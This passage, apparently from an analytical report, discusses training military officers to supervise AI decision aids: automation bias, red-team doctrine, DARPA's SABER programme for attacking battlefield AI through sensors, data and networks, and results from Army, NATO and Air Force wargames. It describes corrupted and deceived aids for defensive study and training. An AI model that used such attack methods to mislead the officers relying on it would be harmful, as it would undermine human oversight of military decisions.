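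Such a simulator could let an aid perform well until a trainee stopped checking it, then corrupt the aid. It could also record every decision to accept or override its advice. But trainees might learn the habits of the simulated enemy, so instructors would also need to test them against human opponents. Katsarov acknowledges that using AI in training carries its own risk of automation bias.

RUSI, a defence think tank in London, argues that commanders need training and experience in how to trust an AI model's inputs and process as well as its outputs. Spoofing changes the inputs, so an officer who has learned only to judge whether an answer looks sensible could miss a well-made deception. RUSI considers trust across the whole organisation even harder, and probably more important. Williams notes that Major General Mick Ryan, who commanded the Australian Defence College, had by 2020 recommended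 basic AI education for officers.

These recommendations don't show what students at British, European or Australian schools do with AI, what they must do without it, or whether anyone grades their decisions about its advice.

### The dispute over AI in coursework

Instructors disagree about how much officers should use AI while they study. Devine and Graham (2026), an Army instructor and a recent graduate of an Army course, report in *Change or Just Cheating?* that officers increasingly hand their thinking and assignments to AI despite restrictions. Some students admitted using AI to generate whole papers, and some said they spent more time deceiving AI detectors than composing their own thoughts.

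Devine and Graham concede that there is little systematic evidence, because cheating with AI is hard to prove. Cheating is also an imperfect guide to how an officer would behave in war. A student who has a chatbot write an essay may want a free evening and not believe the essay is any good. The behaviour is more worrying if it becomes a habit under heavy workload, since officers in an operations room also have too much to read and too little time.

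According to a summary of his views, professor James Lacey wants schools to embrace AI fully because people who learn to work with it will outperform those who don't. He estimates that well over half of his students already use it despite attempted restrictions. Matt Woessner favours a middle course in which students study AI's weaknesses and take some assessments without it, such as oral exams. He has seen students show "strange deference" to AI, questioning their classmates but accepting what AI tells them. This observation is more relevant to supervising AI than students' unauthorised use is, though it is one instructor's impression.

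According to War on the Rocks, Benjamin Jensen wants schools to become smaller and more elite, with faculty who both teach and do applied research on war. Devine and Graham object that this would leave most of the force unprepared. Their objection is strong because more than 100,000 people use Maven.

Devine and Graham propose that students practise both with and without AI. In some assessments, students would respond to an unfolding situation and present their findings live. In others, they would work with AI and be graded on how well they combined its help with their own judgement. The pair have seen a prototype of the second kind, in which an AI agent supported students as they developed courses of action, then gave them rubric-based feedback on how well they had used its potential.

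This comes close to grading supervision, but a rubric about using a tool's potential could penalise good supervision. If the agent has drawn on a forged report and a student sensibly stops using the agent, the student might score badly for using little of its potential. The rubric would need to include credit for rejecting bad advice, and someone other than the agent would have to decide which advice was bad.

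### Judgement first

In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the Command and General Staff College, argue that AI could weaken officers' judgement even when its advice is right. They draw on Aristotle's idea of *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and decide well. People develop it by deliberating and acting, so an officer who repeatedly defers to a machine gets less practice and may lose the ability. Ringquist and Thompson call this moral deskilling.

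They don't oppose using AI, and they think officers who routinely ignore helpful tools may lack prudence. They conclude that training with AI must include teaching officers not to rely on it too much.

The argument is philosophical, and the article doesn't measure any officer's judgement before and after using an aid. The Berlin experiments offer some support, because participants improved less at the manual task their aid had taken over. Students could let AI draft a timeline but weigh the risk to civilians themselves before they see the AI's recommendation.

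Good judgement developed without AI may not be enough to supervise an AI aid. An officer can know what a sound plan looks like without knowing how a particular aid behaves when its data are corrupt.

### Hay's proposal for the combat training centres

Michael Hay's Modern War Institute article proposes experiments outside the classroom, at the Army's combat training centres, where visiting units fight a resident opposing force, and in the wargames that Army schools run. Leaders would prepare their units to operate when AI is degraded, denied or deliberately manipulated, much as soldiers practise with a map and compass in case satellite navigation fails. Hay reports no results from such training.

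The Army sets operating limits for its tanks, and Hay argues that it should also learn the limits of its leaders. Hay suggests, for example, comparing a sleep-deprived unit with a rested one to see whether tired leaders make more errors with AI. Leaders should also question AI in front of subordinates, which might restore some of the discussion that crews in the checklist experiment lost.

Denial, degradation and manipulation of the aid call for different responses, so a trial would have to score them separately. When an enemy denies a unit the aid, the unit should switch promptly to another method. A degraded aid may still be worth using with more checks. Manipulation is the hardest to practise against because the aid appears to work normally, and the unit has to find a source the enemy hasn't corrupted.

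A training centre has an advantage over a war college exam because its controllers can know where the opposing force's vehicles and decoys really are, so they can tell whether a leader was right to accept a label. But the members of a staff influence one another, so each staff counts as roughly one result, however many officers it contains. The Army would therefore need many rotations to separate the effect of lost sleep from ordinary differences between units.

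### The Air Force's plans for AI agents

An AI agent can take several actions before anyone reviews them, which makes it harder to supervise than an aid that gives one piece of advice at a time. Tucker reported in *Will airmen trust AI?* (September 2026) that the US Air Force's plans depend on airmen trusting AI, and that making leaders and operators comfortable with agents will require new doctrine, training and permissions. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* had already called for moving from "deliberate experimentation" to use across the whole organisation.

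Some of the training would be general, such as the basic AI instruction that the US Air Force plans for all airmen (Aviation A2Z, *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen*, 2026). A RAND report recommends certificates that people can accumulate over time and that could also modernise existing officer courses, according to Stassis (*Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, 2026). General instruction can teach people what agents do, but supervising an agent under attack requires practice with that agent.

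Making people comfortable is also a different goal from making their trust accurate. In *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, a recorded Air & Space Forces Association panel, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey described the aim as "high trust human machine teams". Michael Brode's 2025 thesis at the Air Force's Air University instead recommends calibrating trust to a system's reliability and the operating environment. Air University's *Human-Machine Teaming and the Human-Technology Interface* proposes that operators train with and without automation, so that they know when to override it and can carry on if it fails.

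Agents make it harder to write rules for overriding. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the Air Force needs a manual for people who operate them, and that guidance shouldn't assume unexpected behaviour is wrong. An autonomous wingman that suddenly turns might be saving the pilot by distracting an opponent, or about to cause a collision. Pilots who learn to stop every surprising manoeuvre lose much of the benefit of an agent, but if they learn to accept surprises, an enemy who interferes with the agent has more time before anyone objects. A manual could reduce this problem by setting limits that an agent should never cross, such as a minimum distance from other aircraft, and by listing the signs of interference that justify taking over.

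Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that the Air Force also plans to have AI agents play both sides in wargames. Trainees could then face an opponent that adapts to them.

### What the grades leave out

A grade for a plan or an essay can hide how a student treated the AI's advice. Suppose an aid gives two students the same 40 recommendations, of which 32 are right. The first student accepts them all. The second rejects all eight wrong recommendations but also rejects eight right ones. Both make 32 correct decisions. If an enemy then corrupts the aid so that only 20 of 40 recommendations are right, the first student's score falls to 20. The second student would score 35 if they could still spot every wrong recommendation and still rejected a quarter of the right ones.

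To see the difference, an instructor would have to record how often each student accepted wrong recommendations and rejected right ones. The instructor should then repeat the exercise with corrupted data, because a good deception would make errors harder for the second student to avoid too.

The exercise should score omission errors separately, so it should include threats that the aid doesn't report. It should also give a separate score for abandoning an aid, based on how long the student took to recognise that the fault was general and how well they continued the work by another method.

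Schools would also have to test their graduates later. An officer may finish a course with good habits, then spend a year with a reliable aid in a headquarters that values speed. A surprise test at the new post, using the unit's own aid, would show whether the habits had lasted. Comparing the results with those of officers who took the course without the AI training would show whether that training was responsible.

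## Red-team doctrine: challenging the plan and attacking the AI

An officer who has to accept or reject an AI's plan needs a way to question it. Armed forces had methods for doing this with plans before they had AI aids, and they call the practice red teaming. Engineers use the same term for attacking a computer system to find its weaknesses.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team as a group formed to challenge an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), a statement from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, uses the US standards institute's definition, a group authorised to imitate an adversary's attack. An officer who hears that an AI's plan was "red-teamed" should ask which kind of red-teaming was done. Engineers may have attacked the image-recognition software without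 looking at any plan, or planners may have challenged the plan without asking whether an enemy had staged the images it was based on.

### Manuals for questioning a plan

The most detailed American manual is the *Red Team Handbook* from the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, the US Army's red-team school at Fort Leavenworth. Its preface says it isn't official doctrine. The Joint Chiefs of Staff published a note on command red teams in May 2016. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the note says a red team's purposes include guarding against complacency and surprise. NATO calls its version alternative analysis and based it largely on an earlier British guide.

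The 2021 British handbook shifted the emphasis from separate red teams to a "red team mindset", in which people use quick techniques in their daily work. Separate teams take time to set up and may arrive too late, especially when an AI aid can redraft a plan in minutes. But officers who question their own plan lose the main advantage of using outsiders, which is that outsiders have no stake in the plan.

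In the American handbook's key assumptions check, the staff first writes its conclusion where everyone can see it. The staff then lists every assumption, stated or unstated, that must be true for the conclusion to hold. For each assumption, the staff asks how confident they are in it, what could undermine it, and whether it was once true but is now false. To decide where to start, the staff draws a line between any two assumptions when one depends on or influences the other, then examines the assumption with the most lines first.

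A premortem, which the handbook takes from the psychologist Gary Klein, starts by supposing the plan has already failed. Each person spends several minutes alone writing down possible reasons. The leader collects one reason at a time from each person until the lists run out, and nobody may criticise an idea, even with a facial expression. Finally, the staff assigns someone to fix each problem and keeps the list for later review. The handbook recommends doing this just before the staff wargames a course of action, because people become overconfident once they have a plan. A British rule for group discussions would also help: everyone speaks once before anyone speaks again, and senior people speak last.

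Devil's advocacy gives one person the job of arguing against the plan. In the American version, that person builds the best case for the opposite conclusion, using both new evidence and evidence the staff ignored. The British handbook suggests rotating the job and choosing someone who had little part in writing the plan. It also warns that a half-hearted challenge can be worse than none, because the staff becomes more confident in a plan that nobody has really tested.

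To check for deception, the staff first asks whether the enemy has a motive, an opportunity and the means to deceive, and whether it has done so before. The staff then asks how accurate each source is, whether sources conflict, and whether the enemy could be manipulating one. Finally, it includes deception among the competing explanations and compares the evidence for each. Pfaff's method for judging an aid's "fit" needs the same step.

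### Checking an AI-drafted river crossing

Suppose a brigade has to cross a river, and its AI aid recommends a bridge in the north. The aid reports few enemy vehicles near that bridge and puts the enemy's reserve three hours away. The brigade needs two hours to cross, so it appears to have an hour to spare. The staff writes down the conclusion, "we can cross in the north before the enemy reinforces", and finds five assumptions behind it.

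| Assumption | Basis | Linked to |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone feed is genuine and current | The aid's status display | 2, 3, 4 |
| 2. There are few enemy vehicles near the bridge | Drone feed | 1 |
| 3. The bridge is intact | Drone feed | 1, 5 |
| 4. The enemy's reserve is three hours away | Drone feed | 1 |
| 5. The brigade can cross in two hours | The engineers' estimate | 3 |

The drone feed has the most links, so the staff examines it first. An officer points out that a patrol confirmed the picture yesterday, but the enemy has had a night to move. The vehicles in the south could be decoys, and the real reserve could be hidden under netting near the bridge. Looking at the feed again can't settle this, so the staff sends a patrol to the north bank. If the patrol finds fresh tank tracks leading into a wood that looks empty on the map, the staff may not have the hour to spare and should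 reconsider the crossing.

The staff then holds a premortem. The operations officer says, "It is noon, and we are stuck on the near bank. What happened?" One person writes that the enemy mined the bridge, and another that two battalions received different crossing times because a link failed. A third writes that the aid was still using yesterday's pictures. The assumptions check could have missed the confusion over timing, because nobody had realized they were assuming the battalions would receive matching orders.

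An AI draft makes these techniques both easier and harder to use. The British handbook notes that people overvalue ideas they developed themselves, so a staff may criticise a machine's plan more freely than its own. But the handbook also describes anchoring, in which people start from the first answer they see and stay too close to it. In 1940, the British and French expected Germany to repeat its 1914 advance through Belgium, but the main attack came through the Ardennes. A staff that begins with the aid's northern crossing may spend an hour improving it without considering the south.

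Finding the assumptions is also harder because no planner remembers making them. A language model can list its assumptions on request, but the list may omit whatever led to the recommendation. The staff should therefore write its own list before asking for the model's. It should be equally cautious about asking the aid to argue against its own recommendation, because even a good argument will rely on the same drone feed.

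### Few trained people and little evidence

Fewer US officers now have a place to learn these techniques. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that the Army withdrew the Leavenworth school's $2.5 million in funding in October 2021. War on the Rocks reports that the school closed without a designated successor, leaving red-team education scattered across service schools and online modules. Oren, an Army Reserve lieutenant colonel, searched the Army's personnel structure in September 2024 and found 235 positions for trained red-team members across the active Army, the National Guard and the Army Reserve.

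The Army's main planning manual mentions red teaming only ten times in more than 400 pages and says red teamers will mostly be at higher headquarters. The Marine Corps' equivalent mentions red teaming 61 times. Counting mentions is a crude measure, but it supports Oren's view that brigades and battalions rarely have trained red teamers. According to The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Australia's joint planning guide leaves out red teaming at the stage where staffs wargame courses of action, although British, US and NATO doctrine recommend it there.

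Oren argues that embedding red-team members in smaller units improves planning, but the evidence consists of doctrine, interviews and historical cases. A retired brigadier general credits red-team analysis with helping the 7th Infantry Division succeed in Panama in 1989, but there is no way to know how the division would have done without it. Oren also suggests that red teams could have prevented misjudgements before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, though such misjudgements are easier to identify afterwards.

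In the experiments on students, a "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect, and participants sometimes opened the right data without taking them in. A premortem may work better because each person has to produce a specific reason for failure, but it could still become a form that the staff fills in before approving the plan. To find out, an army could give two groups of staffs the same AI-drafted plans, some containing a false assumption, and have only one group hold a premortem. It would then count the false assumptions each group found and the sound plans each group rejected.

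### SABER: attacking the AI

DARPA created the SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to learn how AI systems withstand attack in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page says that the operational security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". Researchers have known since at least 2014 that someone who controls an AI's input can manipulate its output. But they have mostly shown this in laboratories, where they also controlled the data and could see inside the software. An attack that works there may fail outdoors against a moving vehicle with several sensors.

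The plan lasts 24 months. After four months of preparation, an AI red team spends nine months attacking a self-driving ground vehicle and another nine attacking a drone. The last two months are for recording the lessons. Each nine-month exercise includes four experiments of at least a week each, held at the end of months one, three, six and nine.

A "blue team" provides the system under attack. The blue team wants the ground vehicle to cross difficult terrain quickly, and the red team tries to slow it down. The drone carries AI so that it can finish a reconnaissance or strike mission after jamming cuts its link to a human pilot, and the red team tries to make that mission fail.

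The red team combines physical changes to the surroundings, attacks on the AI and its data, computer intrusion, and electronic interference. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the programme, says in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that it uses this range because testers have concentrated on the AI model, while an enemy can also interfere with the environment, the sensors, the data and the links between them. An officer who hears that a model passed its tests should therefore ask whether anyone tested the rest of the system.

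The programme also varies how much the attackers know about the system, from everything to almost nothing, and how easy their attacks are to notice. Officers could worry less about an attack that works only with inside knowledge if the enemy is unlikely to have it. Attacks that are hard to notice call for regular independent checks, since officers can't wait for a warning sign.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to possible contractors, gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness, R:

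R = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower P means more damage. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so that they can be added to P. The three weights, θ, sum to one and set how much each term counts. The goal is for R to be 40% above its starting value by the fourth experiment of each exercise.

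This score is useful for managing a red team but could mislead an officer. If the three terms start equal and have equal weights, a red team that halves its time and cost raises R by 50%, even though its attack does no more damage. The officer needs to know P separately for each kind of attack and condition, such as how far performance falls at night or when the enemy can see but not enter the system.

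SABER also covers only part of what officers supervise. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), it excludes language models and concentrates on AI that recognises or classifies things. Its findings could apply to the part of a targeting aid that labels vehicles in drone video, but would reveal little about a chatbot that drafts plans. According to the FAQ, the red team's effectiveness will also depend on degrading the decisions of the human who oversees the system. But the main measures in Bastian's presentation are speed and mission success, neither of which would show whether that person noticed the attack.

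DARPA planned to start in early November 2025. In February 2026, it announced a $3.9 million contract with BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract that includes field tests. On the original schedule, the ground-vehicle exercise would have finished around the end of November 2026, but the contract dates suggest the work may have started later. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results.

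### Getting the results to officers

SABER's findings have no clear route to the officers who use AI aids. The programme is classified Secret, and its contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. The red team will give feedback to the blue team that provides the system, but making that system more robust is outside the programme's scope. The FAQ's partial list of intended recipients includes the Pentagon's operational testing office, an Army office for simulation and training, and Cyber Command. The Army office could pass lessons on to trainers, but the FAQ doesn't describe an arrangement for this.

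There is reason to keep successful attacks secret, because a list of them would help an enemy, but an officer can recognise that an aid is failing without knowing how to make it fail. For each aid, testers could write a one-page card describing the conditions in which the aid failed, the signs an operator could have seen, and when to stop using it. They might write, for example, that the aid missed most vehicles after one sensor lost its signal, so staff should treat areas without labels as unsearched. They wouldn't need to explain how the red team disrupted the sensor.

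The results could also help set a rule for when to abandon an aid. Suppose a staff checks ten of the aid's labels, chosen at random, against an independent source every hour. Normally 5% of the labels are wrong, but the red team finds that 40% are wrong under a certain attack.

| Abandon the aid if at least | Chance that one check catches the attack | False alarms in normal conditions |
|---|---|---|
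| Two of ten labels are wrong | 95% | About two a day |
| Three of ten labels are wrong | 83% | About one every four days |

Two false alarms a day would probably lead a staff to ignore the rule, so requiring three wrong labels may be better, even though one hour's checks would then miss about one attack in six. The staff could calculate the false-alarm rate from ordinary tests, but it would need results from an AI red team to know how many attacks the rule would catch. The rule also depends on ten independent checks an hour, which a busy staff might not manage.

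A card could itself give officers false confidence if they assume that an aid is safe in any condition the card doesn't mention, much as the Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms still followed wrong diagnoses. The results also become less reliable when developers retrain the software or an enemy invents a new attack. Each card should therefore state which version the testers attacked, when they attacked it and what they didn't try.

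These cards would also improve the techniques for questioning plans. In the river-crossing example, the staff knew that three assumptions depended on the drone feed but had to guess how easily an enemy could falsify it. Test results could replace part of that guess. An officer leading a premortem could use a failure from the tests as one of the imagined reasons for defeat.

### AI-generated adversaries

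AI could also play the enemy in training. *Red Teaming With AI At The Core Of Military Officer Education* (Garinet and Murphy, 19 November 2026) proposes using it to create opponents that adapt during an exercise. Like Katsarov, Garinet and Murphy argue that scripted exercises prepare officers poorly for an enemy who thinks. Human red teams can provide such an enemy, but they need experienced people and a lot of preparation, so schools have to choose between realism and the number of students they can train.

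Garinet and Murphy want AI to vary the scenarios and the enemy's behaviour, while instructors keep control of the teaching. Students would still learn doctrine and standard procedures first. Garinet and Murphy also call for instructor training and continuing evaluation, and say schools should judge the system by the quality of the decisions it helps students make. *Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers* makes a related proposal to use language models in short tactical games, where a shortage of instructors limits the variety of problems students face.

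In the British handbook's terms, this AI would be a red cell, a group that adopts an enemy's point of view, rather than a red team, which examines the staff's reasoning. Beating it would show that a plan worked against one version of the enemy. The students would still need to examine their assumptions, including that the real enemy would behave the same way.

Oren mainly objects that AI can't yet replace human red teams. The article cites a test by US Marine Corps Forces Reserve, published in 2023, in which ChatGPT played the enemy in a wargame. Major Stephen Houghton, who described the test, found ChatGPT's moves impressive at first, but they didn't support one another or follow a coherent strategy. AI has improved so much since then that this result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

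A more capable model could still play a coherent but inaccurate enemy. In CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Ian Sullivan says that players have to understand the intelligence record. He had led the enemy side in nine US military wargames over five years, with support from military and civilian intelligence experts. A model that relies on published doctrine and old battles might miss a recent change in how an enemy uses decoys, and students who defeated it would learn the wrong lesson. As with the half-hearted devil's advocate, the staff would trust its plan more after a weak test. People can misjudge an enemy too, so schools should compare the model's errors with those of the instructors who would otherwise play the role.

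Using one model for both sides also risks having the simulated enemy miss the same weaknesses as the planning aid. Suppose the aid produces 100 plans, each with a serious weakness it failed to detect. If the simulated enemy runs on the same model and also misses 70 of those weaknesses, it can exploit at most 30. A human opponent, or a different model with different information, might find more. But a model from another vendor may have been trained on much of the same material, so it could still miss the same weaknesses.

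Schools could test the proposal by training one group of officers against an AI enemy and another against human opponents for the same number of hours. Both groups would then face a new human opponent who was free to deceive them and their decision aid. Outside the test, officers might do better with an AI enemy because they could practise against it more often, so a second comparison should hold cost constant instead of hours. Intelligence officers should also review the AI's moves before students see them, or at least correct its mistakes afterwards.

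## Wargames and staff experiments with AI aids

In a wargame, players make decisions for the sides in an imagined conflict, and a referee, called an adjudicator, works out the results. Players have to continue from those results, so a wargame can show how a staff treats an AI's advice once a plan starts to go wrong. Since 2025, US and NATO staffs have planned with AI in a series of games and experiments. The aids made planning much faster and sometimes better, but the published accounts contain little information about which advice officers rejected or whether they were right to do so.

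### "The machine said it was okay"

On 18 July 2025, the US Army War College held a game about US Army Pacific for officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which run the Army's forces across a whole region. One team could use Donovan, the generative AI system that Wilcox and Pfaff had criticised. Donovan ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on a classified network. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the organisers initially discouraged the team from using it because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed.

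Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources. The team realised this about 30 minutes into play, but one member still deferred to the AI, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The flawed plan delayed necessary changes and nearly caused the team to lose the game.

Wilcox and Metcalf infer that Donovan's first answer anchored the team's thinking and that automation bias then weakened its judgement. The remark fits automation bias, because the team already had evidence against the plan. Anchoring is harder to establish, because planners also overlook resource limits in plans they wrote themselves, and the article doesn't report how a team without Donovan did. The players found the flaw during the game, so the episode is also an example of a staff catching an aid's error, though late. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential" and say it indicates how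 people are likely to use these systems without training or better models.

The organisers had reason to expect trouble with quantities, because a week-long classified game in May had exposed the weakness with numbers that Wilcox and Pfaff describe. In that game, Donovan also couldn't reliably recall earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. Neither fault was fixed, because the programme that paid for the licences couldn't pay the vendor to do the work. The weakness with numbers may have contributed to July's flawed plan.

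In an exercise on 1 July, Army officers training as strategists had to propose a US policy in response to a Chinese cyberattack. They didn't simply adopt the AI's first recommendation, and their final proposal was far less aggressive. Nobody can say which policy was better.

Wilcox and Metcalf are more interested in the fact that the students' proposals left out Taiwan and the AI never mentioned it. They conclude that generative AI can't reason abductively, by which they mean drawing inferences about a problem that has no precedent. The exercise is weak evidence for this. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, the students missed it too, and the lead facilitator had noticed that student proposals had been omitting it since it dropped out of the news. One session with a 2024 model also can't show what later models are unable to do. The exercise does show that an aid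 may not catch a staff's omission when both work from the same briefing.

### When the AI is the referee

*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by two instructors and four students at the college, describes a wargame held there on 12 November 2025. Two groups of 16 officers planned a campaign against a powerful enemy in the Indo-Pacific, and an AI agent adjudicated their plans. Beforehand, the officers had two hours of training on how to write prompts and override the AI.

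According to the article, the two groups completed nine turns "in total" in under three hours, while groups working by hand finished one or two. After each turn, the AI produced 800 to 1,200 words on losses, fuel, new positions and intelligence. The officers then met for 60 to 90 seconds to check the result. Reading 1,000 words typically takes about four minutes, so they must have divided up the text, read it before the meeting or skimmed it.

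The officers corrected the AI repeatedly. They made the enemy's weapons more lethal when the AI underestimated enemy missile salvos, raised loss estimates that seemed too low, and stopped supply units from moving without orders. The AI also caught a mistake by the officers in the sixth turn, when it found a fuel shortage at a staging base that the supply planners had missed.

The organisers report that the AI groups identified 40% more risks and possible developments than the groups working by hand. But the AI groups played several times as many turns, so they had more chances to find them. The article gives no counts of the AI's errors, the errors officers missed, or the corrections that made a result less accurate. The two hours of override training may have helped, but no group used the AI without that training.

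Another experiment at the college shows how hard it can be to judge an override. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and two students describe a turn in which a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI left the battalion at 75% of its strength and reduced the enemy to 40%. The officers thought this was too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, the AI pointed to the air support and artillery available to the battalion, which the officers had assumed would have only marginal effects. They ran the turn again with less effective support:

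| Artillery | Close air support | Battalion's remaining strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fully available | Fully available | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This showed that the AI had taken the support into account, and it exposed an assumption the officers hadn't noticed. The organisers say it proved that the AI's logic was sound, but the same model produced all four figures from the same reference tables, so they can't show that 75% was realistic. The staff would have needed another source, such as a separate combat simulation. The organisers also call the human "gut check" the final arbiter of realism, although by their own account it was wrong in this case.

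The same experiment suggests that a staff can bias an aid without meaning to. The results consistently favoured the officers' own side when they gave the AI a detailed list of friendly actions, but seemed more realistic to them when they described only the main effort and key tasks. An officer who doubts an aid's advice should therefore also check the prompt that produced it.

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Stavanger, Norway, tested language models as players, referees and assistants on 28 November 2025, in a game called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. When AI played the whole game alone, it produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In a second phase, people played with AI assistance, and the AI was better at teaching the rules than at applying them accurately. According to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025), which gives no error counts, the AI followed the rules much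 better after the organisers rewrote them in a structured format.

An aid that can explain a rule of engagement correctly may still break it in the next plan, so asking the aid whether its plan complies is a weak check. Officers would do better to compare the plan with the rule themselves or use separate software that tests for specific violations.

### Speed and errors in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more figures than the Army or NATO. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) bring companies and military programmers to Las Vegas for about two weeks to build AI tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre, then test the tools in simulated combat.

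In DASH 1, held in April 2025, a US and Canadian staff first worked through a scenario without AI, then used AI in a similar one. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that with AI the staff made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, and that the AI's error rate was about the same as people's. The staff had already practised on the first scenario, which could explain part of the improvement.

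DASH 2, held in July, tested AI aids for matching weapons to targets. The aids answered in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The Air Force rated the software about as accurate as people. In one case, about 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and the Air Force estimated that one change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

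Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the project, said the AI produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the AI's plans contained subtle errors and wouldn't have worked. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that such errors take more expertise to catch. Claude gave The War Zone the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. A battle manager could miss this because the weapon would suit the target on a clear day.

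The number of options makes such errors harder to find. Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% are valid, 90 of those are not, and a crew with an hour for all 20 problems has three minutes for each. The tools ranked their options and often gave reasons, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), so a crew could look at only the first few. That crew would need to know how often the top-ranked options were valid, but the published accounts give only overall rates.

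The suggestions participants valued most may also have been the hardest for them to check. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said the experiment made him think about space, naval and cyber assets he would normally have overlooked, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Someone without that training can benefit from an aid's unfamiliar suggestions but may not be able to tell when one is wrong.

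### The 97% and the 48%

In DASH 3, held in September 2025, people and AI tools planned whole courses of action, such as routing a bomber with refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance support. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account.

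The human planners' 48% score came from people working on unfamiliar problems. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, says in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* that the organisers deliberately took the US, Canadian and British participants outside their normal training, put them under stress and gave them an hour. Most knew air operations best, but the problems included protecting a drifting Navy ship and investigating a strange electronic signal. They had to remember about 20 pages of new material and use unclassified substitutes for their usual data. An experienced staff doing familiar work would probably have scored higher. But wartime staffs also get tired and face unfamiliar problems, so the low score doesn't only reflect a flaw in the test.

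The 97% figure is the score of the best of several tools. That tool's maker had put all the briefing data into a consistent format that its software could use. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operations. The Air Force compared the best tool with people in general, and it did not publish the average for all the tools or the best human crew's score.

When several tools are tested, luck can inflate the best score. If six tools each produced viable plans 85% of the time and testers examined 20 plans from each, the chance that at least one tool scored 95% or higher would be about 69%. Nobody has published the number of plans behind the 97%, so the size of this effect in DASH 3 is unknown. Luck couldn't plausibly explain the whole gap between 97% and 48%. Models have also improved considerably since 2025.

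The DASH 3 simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, which had caused trouble in DASH 2, so organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield by hand. The 97% figure is therefore little evidence that the tools had stopped sending infrared weapons into cloud.

The figures compare AI with people, but an officer supervising an aid needs to know how good the AI's plans are after a person has reviewed them. The published results don't include this. The Air Force needs to know whether human review raised the 97% figure, which would justify some delay, or lowered it because reviewers rejected good plans.

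In May 2026, the Air Force and Space Force connected the three kinds of DASH tool in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended actions against a target, the next matched weapons or other capabilities to each action, and the last built a plan around them. One captain said the tools let a crew complete five or six tasks in the time one had taken before. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that analysis was continuing and gave no figures for the plans' viability.

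Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If three tools are each right 97% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three are right 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time. Henley also reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the crew saw the same interface whichever company's software was running. The shared interface makes the tools easier to use, but an officer who has learned that one company's tool handles weather badly may not know when that tool is running.

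### What an override costs

If an aid plans better than the officer supervising it, most overrides will make things worse. Suppose an aid produces one plan for each of 100 problems, and 97 are viable, as with the best tool in DASH 3. An officer whose own plans are viable 48% of the time reviews all 100, rejects two of the three bad plans and one in ten of the good ones, and replaces each rejected plan with their own. The number of viable plans falls to about 93. To avoid lowering the number, the officer would have to reject fewer than about 2% of the good plans.

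Suppose an enemy corrupts the aid's data so that only 40 of its plans are viable, but the officer reviews them just as well as before.

| What the officer does | Viable plans, aid working normally | Viable plans, aid's data corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every plan | 97 | 40 |
| Reviews the plans and replaces some | 93 | 57 |
| Ignores the aid | 48 | 48 |

The same habit of review loses four plans in normal conditions and saves 17 under attack. It would be worthwhile overall if the enemy corrupted the data more than about 19% of the time. A lower rate would be enough if a failed plan did more harm during an attack, for example by leading aircraft into an ambush. But the example favors the reviewer, because a good deception would make bad plans harder to catch and false data could also spoil the officer's own plans.

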